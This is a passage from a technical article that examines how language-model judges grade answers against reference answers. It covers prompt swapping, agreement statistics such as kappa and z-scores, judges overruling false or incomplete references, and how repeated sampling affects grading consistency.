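The second prompt presents the candidate answer as the reference and has the judge rate the real reference against it. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.llm.models.llm_judge*, which adapts the original metric for another software library, contains both prompts in full. The first prompt allows a 4 only for answers that match the reference in all "terms, topics, numbers, metrics, dates and units". Both prompts tell the judge not to explain its rating, whereas Inspect and MT-Bench ask for the reasoning first.

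Suppose the question is "When and where was Maria born?", the reference is "In Lagos, in March 1990" and the candidate is "In Lagos". A judge could plausibly return these ratings:

| | Text labelled as the reference | Text labelled as the user's answer | Rating | Divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | In Lagos, in March 1990 | In Lagos | 2 | 0.5 |
| Second prompt | In Lagos | In Lagos, in March 1990 | 4 | 1 |

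In the first prompt, the user's answer lacks the date. In the second, the user's answer covers everything in the supposed reference and adds the date. The final score is 0.75.

Averaging can also hide a disagreement. A score of 0.5 can mean that both prompts produced a 2, or that one produced a 0 and the other a 4. A tester who keeps both ratings can tell these cases apart and have a person review the disagreements.

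### What the averaging removes

The swap cancels any tendency to judge a text more harshly because of its label. Averaging scores from two wordings also reduces noise and the effect of either phrasing. But if the judge is lenient under both prompts, or the reference is wrong, the average is wrong too.

NVIDIA's researchers also say the two prompts reduce position bias by presenting the texts in different orders. In PyTorch Geometric's version, however, the candidate comes first in both prompts and only the labels change places. A judge that gave more weight to the first text would therefore favour the candidate both times. Cancelling an order effect would require swapping the texts as well as the labels.

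The swap can also penalize a correct answer for containing more detail than the reference. The second prompt reserves 0 for answers that are "inaccurate, incomplete, or unrelated". Suppose the candidate is "In Lagos, in March 1990, at her grandmother's house", and the extra detail is true. Most people would give it full marks. But the second prompt has the judge grade the real reference, which doesn't mention the house, so a judge that took the wording literally could call the reference incomplete and return 0. Even with a 4 from the first prompt, the final score would be 0.5, lower than the 0.75 for the answer that left out the date. Nobody seems to have published how often the two prompts disagree in this way.

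PyTorch Geometric's program for reading the ratings looks for the digit 4 anywhere in the judge's reply, then for 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a judge ignores the ban on explanations and writes "2 out of 4", the program records a 4 instead of a 2.

### Answer relevancy, which uses no reference

Ragas has another metric with a similar name, answer relevancy, which measures something different. According to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, a language model is given only the answer and writes three questions that the answer could be responding to. An embedding model then turns each of those questions, and the real one, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The score is the average cosine similarity between the real question and the three generated ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and is 1 if the direction is identical.

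In the documentation's example, the question is "Where is France and what is it's capital?" and the answer is "France is in western Europe." A model given this answer would generate questions about where France is but not about its capital, so their similarity to the original question drops. The metric can therefore detect an incomplete answer without using a reference.

The metric can't detect a wrong fact. In another example, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place, and the correct answer, January 15, 1967, scores 0.917. An answer with the wrong year would lead to much the same invented questions and score. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which copies the Ragas method, does guard against evasive answers by setting the score to 0 if the model flags the answer as noncommittal every time.

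A score of 0.917 does not mean "92% correct". Ragas also offers Answer Correctness, which does use a reference. It breaks the answer and the reference into separate statements and compares them. By default, factual agreement makes up three quarters of the score and similarity of meaning makes up the rest.

### How the comparison worked

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 43 open models and 11 closed ones as judges on 1,994 answers. The questions came from six datasets, including general reading-comprehension questions, technical support questions and questions about company documents. Four models from the Llama and Mixtral families wrote the answers, working with no documents, with documents found by a search, or with the correct documents.

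Three trained graders marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with the reference. Before the main work, they had to reach 80% accuracy in a trial of 350 tasks. Cohen's kappa between pairs of graders averaged 0.801.

Each of the 54 judges had to pass two tests. The first required a correlation of at least 0.80 between the judge's Answer Accuracy scores and the average human marks, and 36 judges passed. The second compared the judge's kappa with the human graders' kappas, and 27 of the 36 passed. The researchers called 23 of the 27 "human-like" and the other 4 "super-consistent". The table shows a selection of the 54 judges.

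| Judge | Correlation | Kappa | z-score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.880 | 0.811 | 1.43 | Super-consistent |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.879 | 0.812 | 1.34 | Super-consistent |
| Bagel 34B | 0.872 | 0.804 | 1.01 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.862 | 0.792 | 0.41 | Human-like |
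| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 | −0.44 | Human-like |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Neither |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.809 | 0.720 | −1.85 | Neither |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.800 | 0.730 | −2.73 | Neither |

### Why correlation misses a harsh judge

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. The calculation subtracts each grader's average, so a constant difference between the graders does not affect the result.

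Suppose people give five answers a 1 and another five a 0.5, and a judge scores every answer half a point lower. The correlation is 1, although the judge never gives the same mark as the people. The judge's average is 0.25, and the people's is 0.75. Chance agreement is 0.25, since both use the mark 0.5 half the time, so kappa is (0 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about −0.33.

*Judge's Verdict* gives a milder, hypothetical example of a judge that scores about 0.3 points too low, with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45. No real judge in the study had a correlation above 0.88.

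A judge that is too harsh by a constant amount can still show which of two systems is better, because lowering both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. But if a tester reports the percentage of questions that one system answers correctly, that figure will be too low.

The principle is right, but the study's data barely illustrate it. All 27 judges that passed both tests had correlations of at least 0.826, and the nine that passed only the first had correlations between 0.800 and 0.823. Raising the correlation cutoff from 0.80 to 0.825 would therefore have selected the same 27 judges without calculating kappa. The closest example is a small reversal between two judges, where GPT-4o had a higher correlation than Llama 3.1 8B (0.818 against 0.800) but a slightly lower kappa (0.728 against 0.730).

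The simplest way to find a harsh or lenient judge is to report the average difference between its scores and the human ones. The NVIDIA researchers don't report this, but *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) does, for two small judges that scored answers from 0 to 100 without references. On average, Llama 3 8B scored answers 23 points higher than the human graders did, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored them 9.5 points higher.

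*Judge's Verdict* also doesn't explain how its kappa treats scores that fall between the marks human graders could give. Averaging a judge's two ratings can produce such scores, 0.25 or 0.75, but the paper's formula counts exact matches. If these scores were counted as disagreements, a judge's kappa would fall whenever the ratings from its two prompts differed by one step, even if their average was close to the human mark.

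### What a z-score from three pairs can support

The researchers describe their second test as a "Turing Test for judges", after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether people can tell a machine from a person in conversation. It uses a z-score:

z = (judge's average kappa with the graders − mean kappa between graders) / standard deviation of the kappas between graders

A judge counts as human-like if z is between −1 and 1, and as super-consistent if it is above 1.

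Three graders make only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers, far too few to measure a spread. The numbers also aren't independent, because each grader belongs to two of the pairs. Even if they were independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate.

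The formula also divides by three, whereas the usual estimate from a sample divides by two. This understates the spread and inflates every z-score. Correcting it lowers Bagel 34B's z-score from 1.01 to 0.82, which would class it as human-like, and Mixtral 8x22B's from 1.45 to 1.18. Because the spread is uncertain, Mixtral's corrected score is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.3.

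The published z-scores don't fit the formula. If the same three people graded the same 1,994 answers throughout, the human mean and spread should be the same for every judge, and a higher kappa should always give a higher z-score. But GPT-4.5 has a higher kappa than Bagel 34B (0.806 against 0.804) but a lower z-score (0.90 against 1.01), and the two are in different classes. Llama 3.1 8B has almost the same kappa as GPT-4o, but its z-score is more than one point lower.

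Han and colleagues at NVIDIA say that the human average changes with the judge that joins the group, but their formula for it uses only pairs of people. The average is also too low. A z-score of zero falls at a kappa of about 0.78, not 0.801, so GPT-4.1 can have a positive z-score even though it agrees with people less than they agree with each other.

Comparing the kappas directly is simpler. Five judges scored above 0.801, the graders' kappa with each other, and the best exceeded it by only 0.012. With about 2,000 answers, the sampling error of a kappa is roughly 0.01. It is therefore safe to conclude that a couple of dozen judges agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and that there is little evidence for separating human-like judges from super-consistent ones.

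The two names are also misleading. "Super-consistent" suggests that the judge repeats its own scores, but the study measured only agreement with people. "Human-like" suggests that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as people, but kappa measures only how much they disagree, not on which answers. A judge could have a typical human kappa and still misgrade a type of answer that no person would.

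### Is it good to agree with people more than they agree with each other?

The researchers offer two interpretations of a judge that does this, without choosing between them. It may be finding the right mark more reliably than any one person, or it may be ignoring subtleties that cause people to disagree for good reasons.

A simple model suggests which is more likely. Suppose half the answers are correct, and each grader gets 95% of them right and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two graders then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), for a kappa of 0.81. A judge that made no mistakes would agree with each grader 95% of the time, for a kappa of 0.90. In this model, a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other only if it is more accurate than a single grader, so the higher agreement is a merit.

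Human agreement in the study was close to the model's 0.81, so a flawless judge should have reached about 0.90. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the leading judges, scored 0.813, which would make it about as accurate as one trained grader, with room to improve.

The conclusion is weaker if the graders make the same mistakes. These graders had the same training, example answers and references. A judge that repeated their shared errors would score higher than one that avoided them. Some disagreements also have no right answer, such as whether an answer missing one minor detail deserves 0.5 or 1. In those cases, a judge that matches the majority reading gets a higher kappa without being any more correct.

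High agreement seems mostly good when comparing a factual answer with a reference, since there is usually a fact about whether the two match. The worry about lost subtlety applies more to essays or content moderation, which the study did not test. New experts could settle the question by reviewing the answers where a leading judge disagreed with most of the graders and deciding who was right.

### Why newer and larger models did not lead

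Three of the top four judges were open models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-5 Chat, one of the newest models in the study, failed the second test. The NVIDIA researchers conclude that training matters more than size. Their own results show that size matters a good deal up to a point:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.560 (1B) | 0.686 (12B) | 0.812 (27B) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.532 (7B) | 0.753 (32B) | 0.785 (72B) |
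| Llama 3.1 | 0.730 (8B) | 0.798 (70B) | 0.790 (405B) |

The figures are kappas, and model sizes are in billions of parameters. The smallest model was the worst judge in every family, but Llama 3.1 was no better above 70 billion parameters than at 70 billion.

Newer versions of a model often agreed less with the human graders. Among Llama models with 70 billion parameters, kappa fell from 0.811 for version 3 to 0.798 for 3.1 and 0.786 for 3.3. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.723 for GPT-4 to 0.806 for GPT-4.5, then fell to 0.720 for GPT-5 Chat.

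One likely reason is that most of these comparisons are easy. Deciding whether "March" matches "in March" takes some language ability but no advanced mathematics, so a larger model's extra ability helps little. This would explain why the large models performed similarly, but not why some newer ones did worse.

The instructions may explain that. The human graders gave full marks to an answer that fully addressed the question. The Answer Accuracy prompts, at least as PyTorch Geometric reproduces them, require every number, date and unit to match, and one of them gives 0 for an incomplete answer where the graders would have given 0.5. A model that follows these instructions more exactly would grade more strictly than the people did and get a lower kappa. The prompts' ban on explanations may also hold back models that do better when they reason first. Both ideas are guesses, but they would be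 easy to test by giving the judges the graders' instructions and letting them reason.

Some newer judges may also have been right where the graders were wrong. The study can't detect this because it treats the human marks as correct.

The order of the judges isn't very stable either. Ragas' reference page *Metrics* gives a different top ten for the same metric, led by NVIDIA's own Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B with a correlation of about 0.92. In *Judge's Verdict* that model came 13th, with 0.852. Gemma 2 2B, tenth on the Ragas page, had a correlation of only 0.740 in the larger study and failed the first test. Tiwari's two judges also appear in *Judge's Verdict*, where Llama 3 8B correlated with people better than Qwen 2.5 7B (0.778 against 0.670). In Tiwari's test, which used different questions and no references, Qwen had the higher correlation (0.340 against 0.275).

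*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) also found that a mid-sized judge can be enough. Five judges compared short factual answers with references, and their verdicts were checked against the majority vote of three graduate students. Across 16 combinations of dataset and answering model, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average kappa, 0.835, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3 at 0.803. Mistral 7B had the lowest, 0.750, although it beat GPT-3.5 on several combinations.

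Choosing the strongest model is therefore a poor rule for grading plain factual answers. Once a judge is good enough for the comparison, how well its instructions match the tester's standard probably matters more than its general ability. Harder comparisons, like those in JudgeBench and VerifyBench, still need a stronger judge. *Judge's Verdict* also predates the strongest models of 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 graded almost perfectly with references in the solar-cell study, so there is little reason to think today's best models are bad at this.

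### A human check from 2026

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents remember long records of their own actions. Its judge, the mid-sized model Qwen3-32B, received the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and could reply only "yes" or "no". To check the judge, at least two people labelled 300 of GPT-5.2's answers, 50 from each of six areas such as web browsing and games, and a third person helped to settle disagreements.

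| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 190 | 7 |
| Judge: incorrect | 15 | 88 |

The judge matched the human label on 278 of the 300 answers (92.7%), with a kappa of about 0.83. It rejected 7.3% of the correct answers and accepted 7.4% of the incorrect ones.

These rates are almost equal, but the errors don't cancel because GPT-5.2 gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. Its accuracy was 65.7% by the judge's grades and 68.3% by the human grades. For a system with only 20% of its answers correct, the same error rates would raise the measured accuracy to about 24%. The judge would make the gap between weak and strong systems look smaller than it is. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on a weaker system's answers, which can't be confirmed here because all 300 answers came from GPT-5.2.

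Zhao and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B with four other judges. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of the verdicts but with DeepSeek-V3.2 on only 84.7%. These verdicts were all on a single model's answers, so they can't support the researchers' suggestion that the choice of judge would not affect how their benchmark ranks different systems. A better test would be to regrade several systems' answers with DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge that disagreed most with Qwen3-32B, and see whether the ranking changed.

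## When the reference is wrong, incomplete or contradicts the judge

The comparisons so far mostly assumed that the reference was right and that the judge would use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second assumption by giving 13 judges deliberately false references.

### Four pairings of reference and answer

The researchers took up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). They replaced the references with false ones in two ways. A random swap used an answer of the same type from another question in the same dataset, so a person replaced a person and a number replaced a number. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that someone might believe.

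GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers to each question, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. Two references and two candidates make four pairings, each with a known right verdict. One question asks how many UC schools, or campuses of the University of California, there are:

| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | There are 10 campuses. | Correct |
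| 10 | There are 126 campuses. | Incorrect |
| 126 | There are 10 campuses. | Incorrect |
| 126 | There are 126 campuses. | Correct |

The right verdict depends only on whether the candidate answer agrees with the reference, even if the reference is wrong. A program could grade this example by comparing the numbers.

Many of the judges could not. The table shows results for random swaps on SciQ, where the judges did worst. The first two columns of figures give accuracy, where random guessing would get 50%. The last two cover only the false references, and a judge that followed the reference would have 100% in the first of these and 0% in the second.

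| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepted answers matching the false reference | Accepted true answers contradicting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
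| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |

(For the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, the last two columns imply an accuracy of 84.5%. The paper doesn't explain the small difference.)

Judges with similar accuracy can make very different mistakes. When the reference is false, a judge that graded only by the facts would score 0%, because it would accept every true answer and reject every false one. A judge that required an answer to be true and to match the reference would score 50% by rejecting everything, and a judge satisfied with either would score the same by accepting everything.

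GPT-4o accepted about 14% of answers whether or not they matched the reference, so its verdicts were almost no help in telling which answers matched. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B accepted most answers, matching or not. Llama-3.3-70B accepted true answers nearly twice as often as answers that matched the reference, so it did worse than guessing.

Lee and colleagues' description of the problem as judges disregarding the reference only partly fits GPT-4o, which also rejected 85.5% of the true answers, presumably because they contradicted the reference. If the answer key contained a mistake like these, GPT-4o would usually mark the tested model wrong whatever it answered.

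### Evidence that the judge's own knowledge is the cause

The researchers attribute these errors to facts that the judges learned in training. The most direct evidence comes from 50 cases in which asking GPT-4o to explain itself had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. The researchers read the explanations and found that GPT-4o had relied on outside facts in all 50. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate answer were Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer should be Shere Khan, and that the candidate was therefore wrong.

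Judges also lost more accuracy on questions where they were likely to have learned more in training. Accuracy fell further when the false reference named one of the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia views than when it named one of the 50 with the fewest. A model has learned enough about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the star of *The Elephant Man*, but it may have learned nothing about an obscure person. Accuracy also fell further for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

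In another test, each judge first answered the questions itself. Where its answer differed from the true reference, that answer became the false reference. GPT-4o, for example, answered "secularism" where the true reference was "separationism". With these false references, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so judges can follow a replaced reference when they agree with it.

This result is less conclusive than it looks. The judge disagreed with the original reference on these questions, so if its own knowledge had decided the verdicts, its accuracy should have been clearly lower with the original reference than with the swapped one. Accuracy was nearly the same with both, probably because the judge had answered these questions wrongly or in different words and may not have been confident about them. The judge's knowledge probably matters most when it is confident.

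*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found the same tendency in a small check of 50 answers. GPT-4o's kappa with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one case, the tested model had to answer from a passage that said people can treat a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes". The model said yes and repeated the advice, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful.

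If the two verdicts were about equally common, the gap between those kappas is only about three answers out of 50. The toothache answer is also debatable, since many grading instructions penalize false additions. The study supports Lee and colleagues' explanation but is not enough to establish it.

### Size, reasoning and prompts

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem, and they are right about model size. On SciQ with random swaps, the drop was 42.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model and 57.6 points for the 72-billion-parameter one. A larger model has learned more facts that can conflict with the reference.

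But some of the judges they tested nearly avoided this problem. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. The best comparison is between the two versions of Qwen-3-30B, which are the same size, but only one reasons at length before answering. The ordinary version lost 49.3 points on SciQ and the reasoning version lost 13.8. Reasoning helped the small Qwen-3-4B much less, as it lost 44.3 points without reasoning and 40 with it.

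Sun and colleagues suspect that the problem could be worse with stronger models. When they told GPT-5.2 to answer only from a passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage contained an implausible claim that contradicted its prior knowledge. However, they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and comparing two short texts is easier than answering from a passage. GPT-5's results as a judge are better evidence, and they suggest that today's strongest reasoning models would mostly follow the reference, but nobody seems to have repeated the judging experiment on those models.

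The researchers tried to fix the problem with prompts, but only on GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when the reference was false.

| Prompt | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Use only the reference, not outside knowledge | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Examples with false references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
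| Reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| Reason first, then take a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 |

Telling the judge to use only the reference helped in every column, but not enough. Having it reason first helped with plausible swaps and on PopQA but made the random swaps on SciQ much worse. GPT-4o lost 66.2 points there, which leaves its accuracy at 34% or less, worse than guessing. When it reasoned first, it evidently moved from rejecting everything toward grading by the facts. Majority voting over several attempts barely changed this, as one would expect of a bias.

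In these results, prompts did not fix the problem in GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The reasoning prompt left out the instruction to ignore outside knowledge, so the most obvious combination, reasoning with that instruction, remains untested.

### When overruling the reference is a mistake

The researchers defined any departure from the reference as a mistake in this experiment. In a real test, whether a departure is a mistake depends on why the judge and the reference disagree.

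Sometimes the reference is wrong, as Krumdick and colleagues found for 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references they checked. A judge that follows a wrong reference fails correct answers, while one that relies on its own knowledge would do better if that knowledge were correct. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges using their own answers as references did worse where those answers were wrong, because they penalized correct ones.

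The judge is clearly wrong to overrule the reference when the reference contains something the judge could not have learned. If a country elects a new president after the judge's training ends, the judge may reject the right name. The tested models with the most recent information would then lose the most marks. Lee and colleagues' results on changing facts are somewhat reassuring, because judges resist the reference less on questions whose answers change often. The risk is greater when a fact was stable for decades and has just changed.

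Researchers sometimes alter the facts in a passage to test whether a model is reading it or answering from memory. A judge that grades by the real facts instead of the reference would reward models that ignored the passage.

With private data, such as one company's holiday rules, the judge usually has no memory that could conflict with the reference, so the main danger is that it will follow a wrong reference. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check the values an AI agent passes to software, such as the ID of a rental car, against a reference stating the expected value. Replacing the expected value with a wrong one, and changing nothing else, lowered the share of correct values that four judges accepted by 15 to 57 percentage points and raised the share of wrong values they accepted by 20 to 58 points. These figures come from the two benchmarks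 whose wrong values were real model errors.

This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' result, although the two seem to conflict. A judge has probably learned that *The Jungle Book*'s villain is Shere Khan, but it can't have learned which ID belongs to a certain car in Perth. It is therefore unlikely to reject a wrong reference in tests of private or invented records, including the conversations in the memory benchmark LoCoMo, which makes wrong references especially harmful in those tests.

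A tester can get most of the benefit of the judge's knowledge without letting it change the score by asking the judge separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference itself looks wrong. The match judgment decides the score, and a person checks the cases where the reference was flagged.

Some tests need to let the judge depart from the reference. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, gives three judges the case, a reference solution and the essay. They may credit an answer that differs from the solution only if it is legally sound. This is reasonable because lawyers can reach different defensible conclusions, but the grade then depends on how accurate the judges are about the law.

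### References that leave out correct answers

Even a true reference can lead a judge to reject correct answers if it doesn't list them all. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* measured how often this happens with open factual questions. A judge that compared 624 answers with the references made 5 lenient errors (accepting a wrong answer) and 66 strict ones (rejecting a correct answer), mostly because the references were incomplete. Together, these errors would lower the measured accuracy by about 10 points.

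In a later sample, people looked up the facts for 400 answers already labelled correct or incorrect according to whether they agreed with the references. About 30% of those labelled incorrect were factually correct, but only about 4% of those labelled correct were factually wrong. So a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it's wrong. The 30% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all answers, and the sample was designed to have equal numbers of both labels.

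In two examples, the human graders accepted an answer that the reference-based judge rejected. One system was asked for the largest city in Ohio and answered Columbus, but the references listed only Cleveland, which used to be the largest. Another was asked where in Australia the character Dame Edna Everage comes from and answered Melbourne, but the references listed only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne.

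Stale references can also affect which system looks better. On the Ohio question, a system with old information scores higher than one with current information.

One solution is to give the judge more evidence. FactForm, the grader proposed in the same study, accepts an answer that matches a reference. If there is no match, it usually consults a short note that a language model, given only the question, has written from Wikipedia. The table compares FactForm with a judge that was given only the references and returned yes-or-no verdicts, with both graders running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

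| | References only | FactForm |
|---|---|---|
| Credit withheld from correct answers | 19.8% | 8.2% |
| Credit given to wrong answers | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| Cost per answer | $0.0008 | $0.0034 |

FactForm withheld much less credit from correct answers but gave more to wrong ones. For example, it accepted 9 as the number for a gale on the Beaufort scale, where the answer is 8, because its note loosely described a gale as covering both. (The cost is for two runs of each grader.)

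FactForm's advantage came entirely from answers that did not match the references. On answers labeled as matching the references, the simpler judge made fewer errors. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge model, FactForm was not clearly more accurate than judges with references alone. If the references are complete and current, looking up more facts adds cost and can introduce errors.

Another solution is a better answer key. A set of acceptable answers covers alternative names and different levels of detail, and a date in the question settles which city is the largest. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses separate grading prompts for questions with one answer, questions with several and ambiguous questions. Its judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.0%, 99.3% and 100% of the answers, respectively. But the annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge, so this agreement doesn't show whether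 the answer sets were complete.

### When one reference is enough

Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with one right answer but not on news summaries. The table shows the difference in balanced accuracy, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge for both. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty text the judge flags and the share of correct text it leaves alone, so guessing would score 0.5.

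| What the judge received | Short answers | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reference nor source | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source text | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference and source text | 0.903 | 0.618 |

Each question in the short-answer test had one correct answer, so an answer that disagreed with the reference was wrong, and the judge only had to find the disagreement. With the reference alone, the judge flagged just 4.4% of the correct answers.

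Two good summaries can pick different details. Suppose an article reports that a factory fire injured three people and started in a storeroom. The reference summary mentions the injuries, and the candidate mentions the storeroom. A judge with only the reference may call the candidate's sentence an error because nothing in the reference supports it. In the experiment, the judge flagged 85% of the correct sentences when it had only the reference and 31% when it had only the article. With both it flagged 70%, so it seems to have relied mainly on the reference, perhaps because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article.

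Kumar and colleagues point out that part of the reference's advantage on short answers is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and recognizing it takes almost no skill. Catching wrong answers is a fairer test, and the judge did only slightly better at it with the reference (88.2%) than with the source text (85.0%). Two further runs gave nearly the same results for both tasks, which rules out chance variation in the judge. The researchers used only one judge and one dataset for each task, so the size of the effect could differ with other judges or datasets.

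Before relying on one reference, it helps to ask whether a well-informed person could give a correct answer that disagrees with it. For a calculation with a single result, or a date at a stated precision, the answer is usually no. One reference also works for a measured quantity if the instructions say how much error to allow, like the 5% margin in the solar-cell study. If a question asks for any one example of something, the reference needs to list all the valid examples. For a summary, the judge needs the source text.

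## Asking the same judge the same question 3, 20 and 50 times

Combining repeated grades removes much of a judge's noise but multiplies the compute needed. How much it helps depends on whether the tester needs reliable grades for individual answers or only for the average over a whole test.

### Averaging 20 scores

An early method called G-Eval uses the variation as information about how good the text is. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had GPT-4 grade each text 20 times at a temperature of 1 and combined the grades into an expected score:

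expected score = sum of (each possible score × the share of repeats that gave it)

Suppose a judge grades two answers 20 times each on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Repeats giving 3 | Repeats giving 4 | Repeats giving 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 12 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 6 | 12 | 2 | 3.8 |

Answer A's average score is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2. The most common score is 4 for both answers, and only the average shows that the judge tends to score A higher. If the judge scored each answer once, A would score higher 45% of the time.

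The first few repeats bring most of the benefit. In this example, a single score has a standard deviation of 0.6, which falls to 0.27 for the average of five repeats and 0.13 for the average of 20. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that G-Eval's results changed little with five or more samples.

*Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses G-Eval to compare answers with a reference on a scale from 0 to 4, again with 20 runs at a temperature of 1. As with the Ragas score, the average can hide disagreement between runs, since ten 2s and ten 4s have the same average as twenty 3s.

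Some models report the probability of each possible next word, so a tester can calculate the expected score from one request. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does this with GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 100. If the judge gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%, the score is 34. This works best when the judge gives its score immediately. If it reasons first, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, which could differ on a repeat.

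### Three repeats with open models

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested how often three open models gave the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. The models judged whether news summaries were consistent with the articles. In one example, the article describes sightings of a white humpback whale off Australia, but the summary says someone captured it off the Western Isles.

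Each judge graded every summary three times. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs, followed by balanced accuracy against human labels. "No sampling" means the judge always picked the most likely next word.

| Judge | Alpha | One run (average) | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
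| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.8, and all three judges were below that. The researchers also tried up to ten runs and found no significant effect on alpha. This is expected because alpha measures how well one run agrees with another, so more runs make the estimate more precise but don't make the judge more consistent.

A judge with sampling turned off seems about as accurate as one ordinary run, so the tester loses the 1.2 to 2.5 points that a majority vote added. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but their evidence is thin. Without sampling, Qwen 3 scored 0.2 points below its average run, while the standard deviation between its runs was 0.32 points. The losses for the other two judges were also no larger than the normal variation between runs.

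The same judges were less consistent on MT-Bench's pairwise comparisons. Their alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, and Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the examples. Norman and colleagues tested judges on MT-Bench that all had alphas of at least 0.888. The difference is probably in large part because those judges ran at temperature zero, although the models and prompts also differed.

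### Fifty repeats on close comparisons

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pair of answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of repeats in which the verdict differs from the judge's most common one. If 43 repeats favour one answer and 7 favour the other, the flip rate is 14%.

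The flip rate averaged 13.6% across the 29 questions, but few questions were close to that average. It averaged 2.9% on 14 questions and 23.6% on the other 15. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning question where the most common of the three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie) received only 22 of the 50 votes.

Two repeats disagree more often than a single repeat flips, because either one can differ from the majority verdict. On a question with a flip rate of 20% and no ties, they disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

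Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. When the judges scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. These flip rates are therefore probably higher than a tester would see when grading ordinary answers against a reference. On knowledge questions, the closest to that task, both judges had flip rates below 5%.

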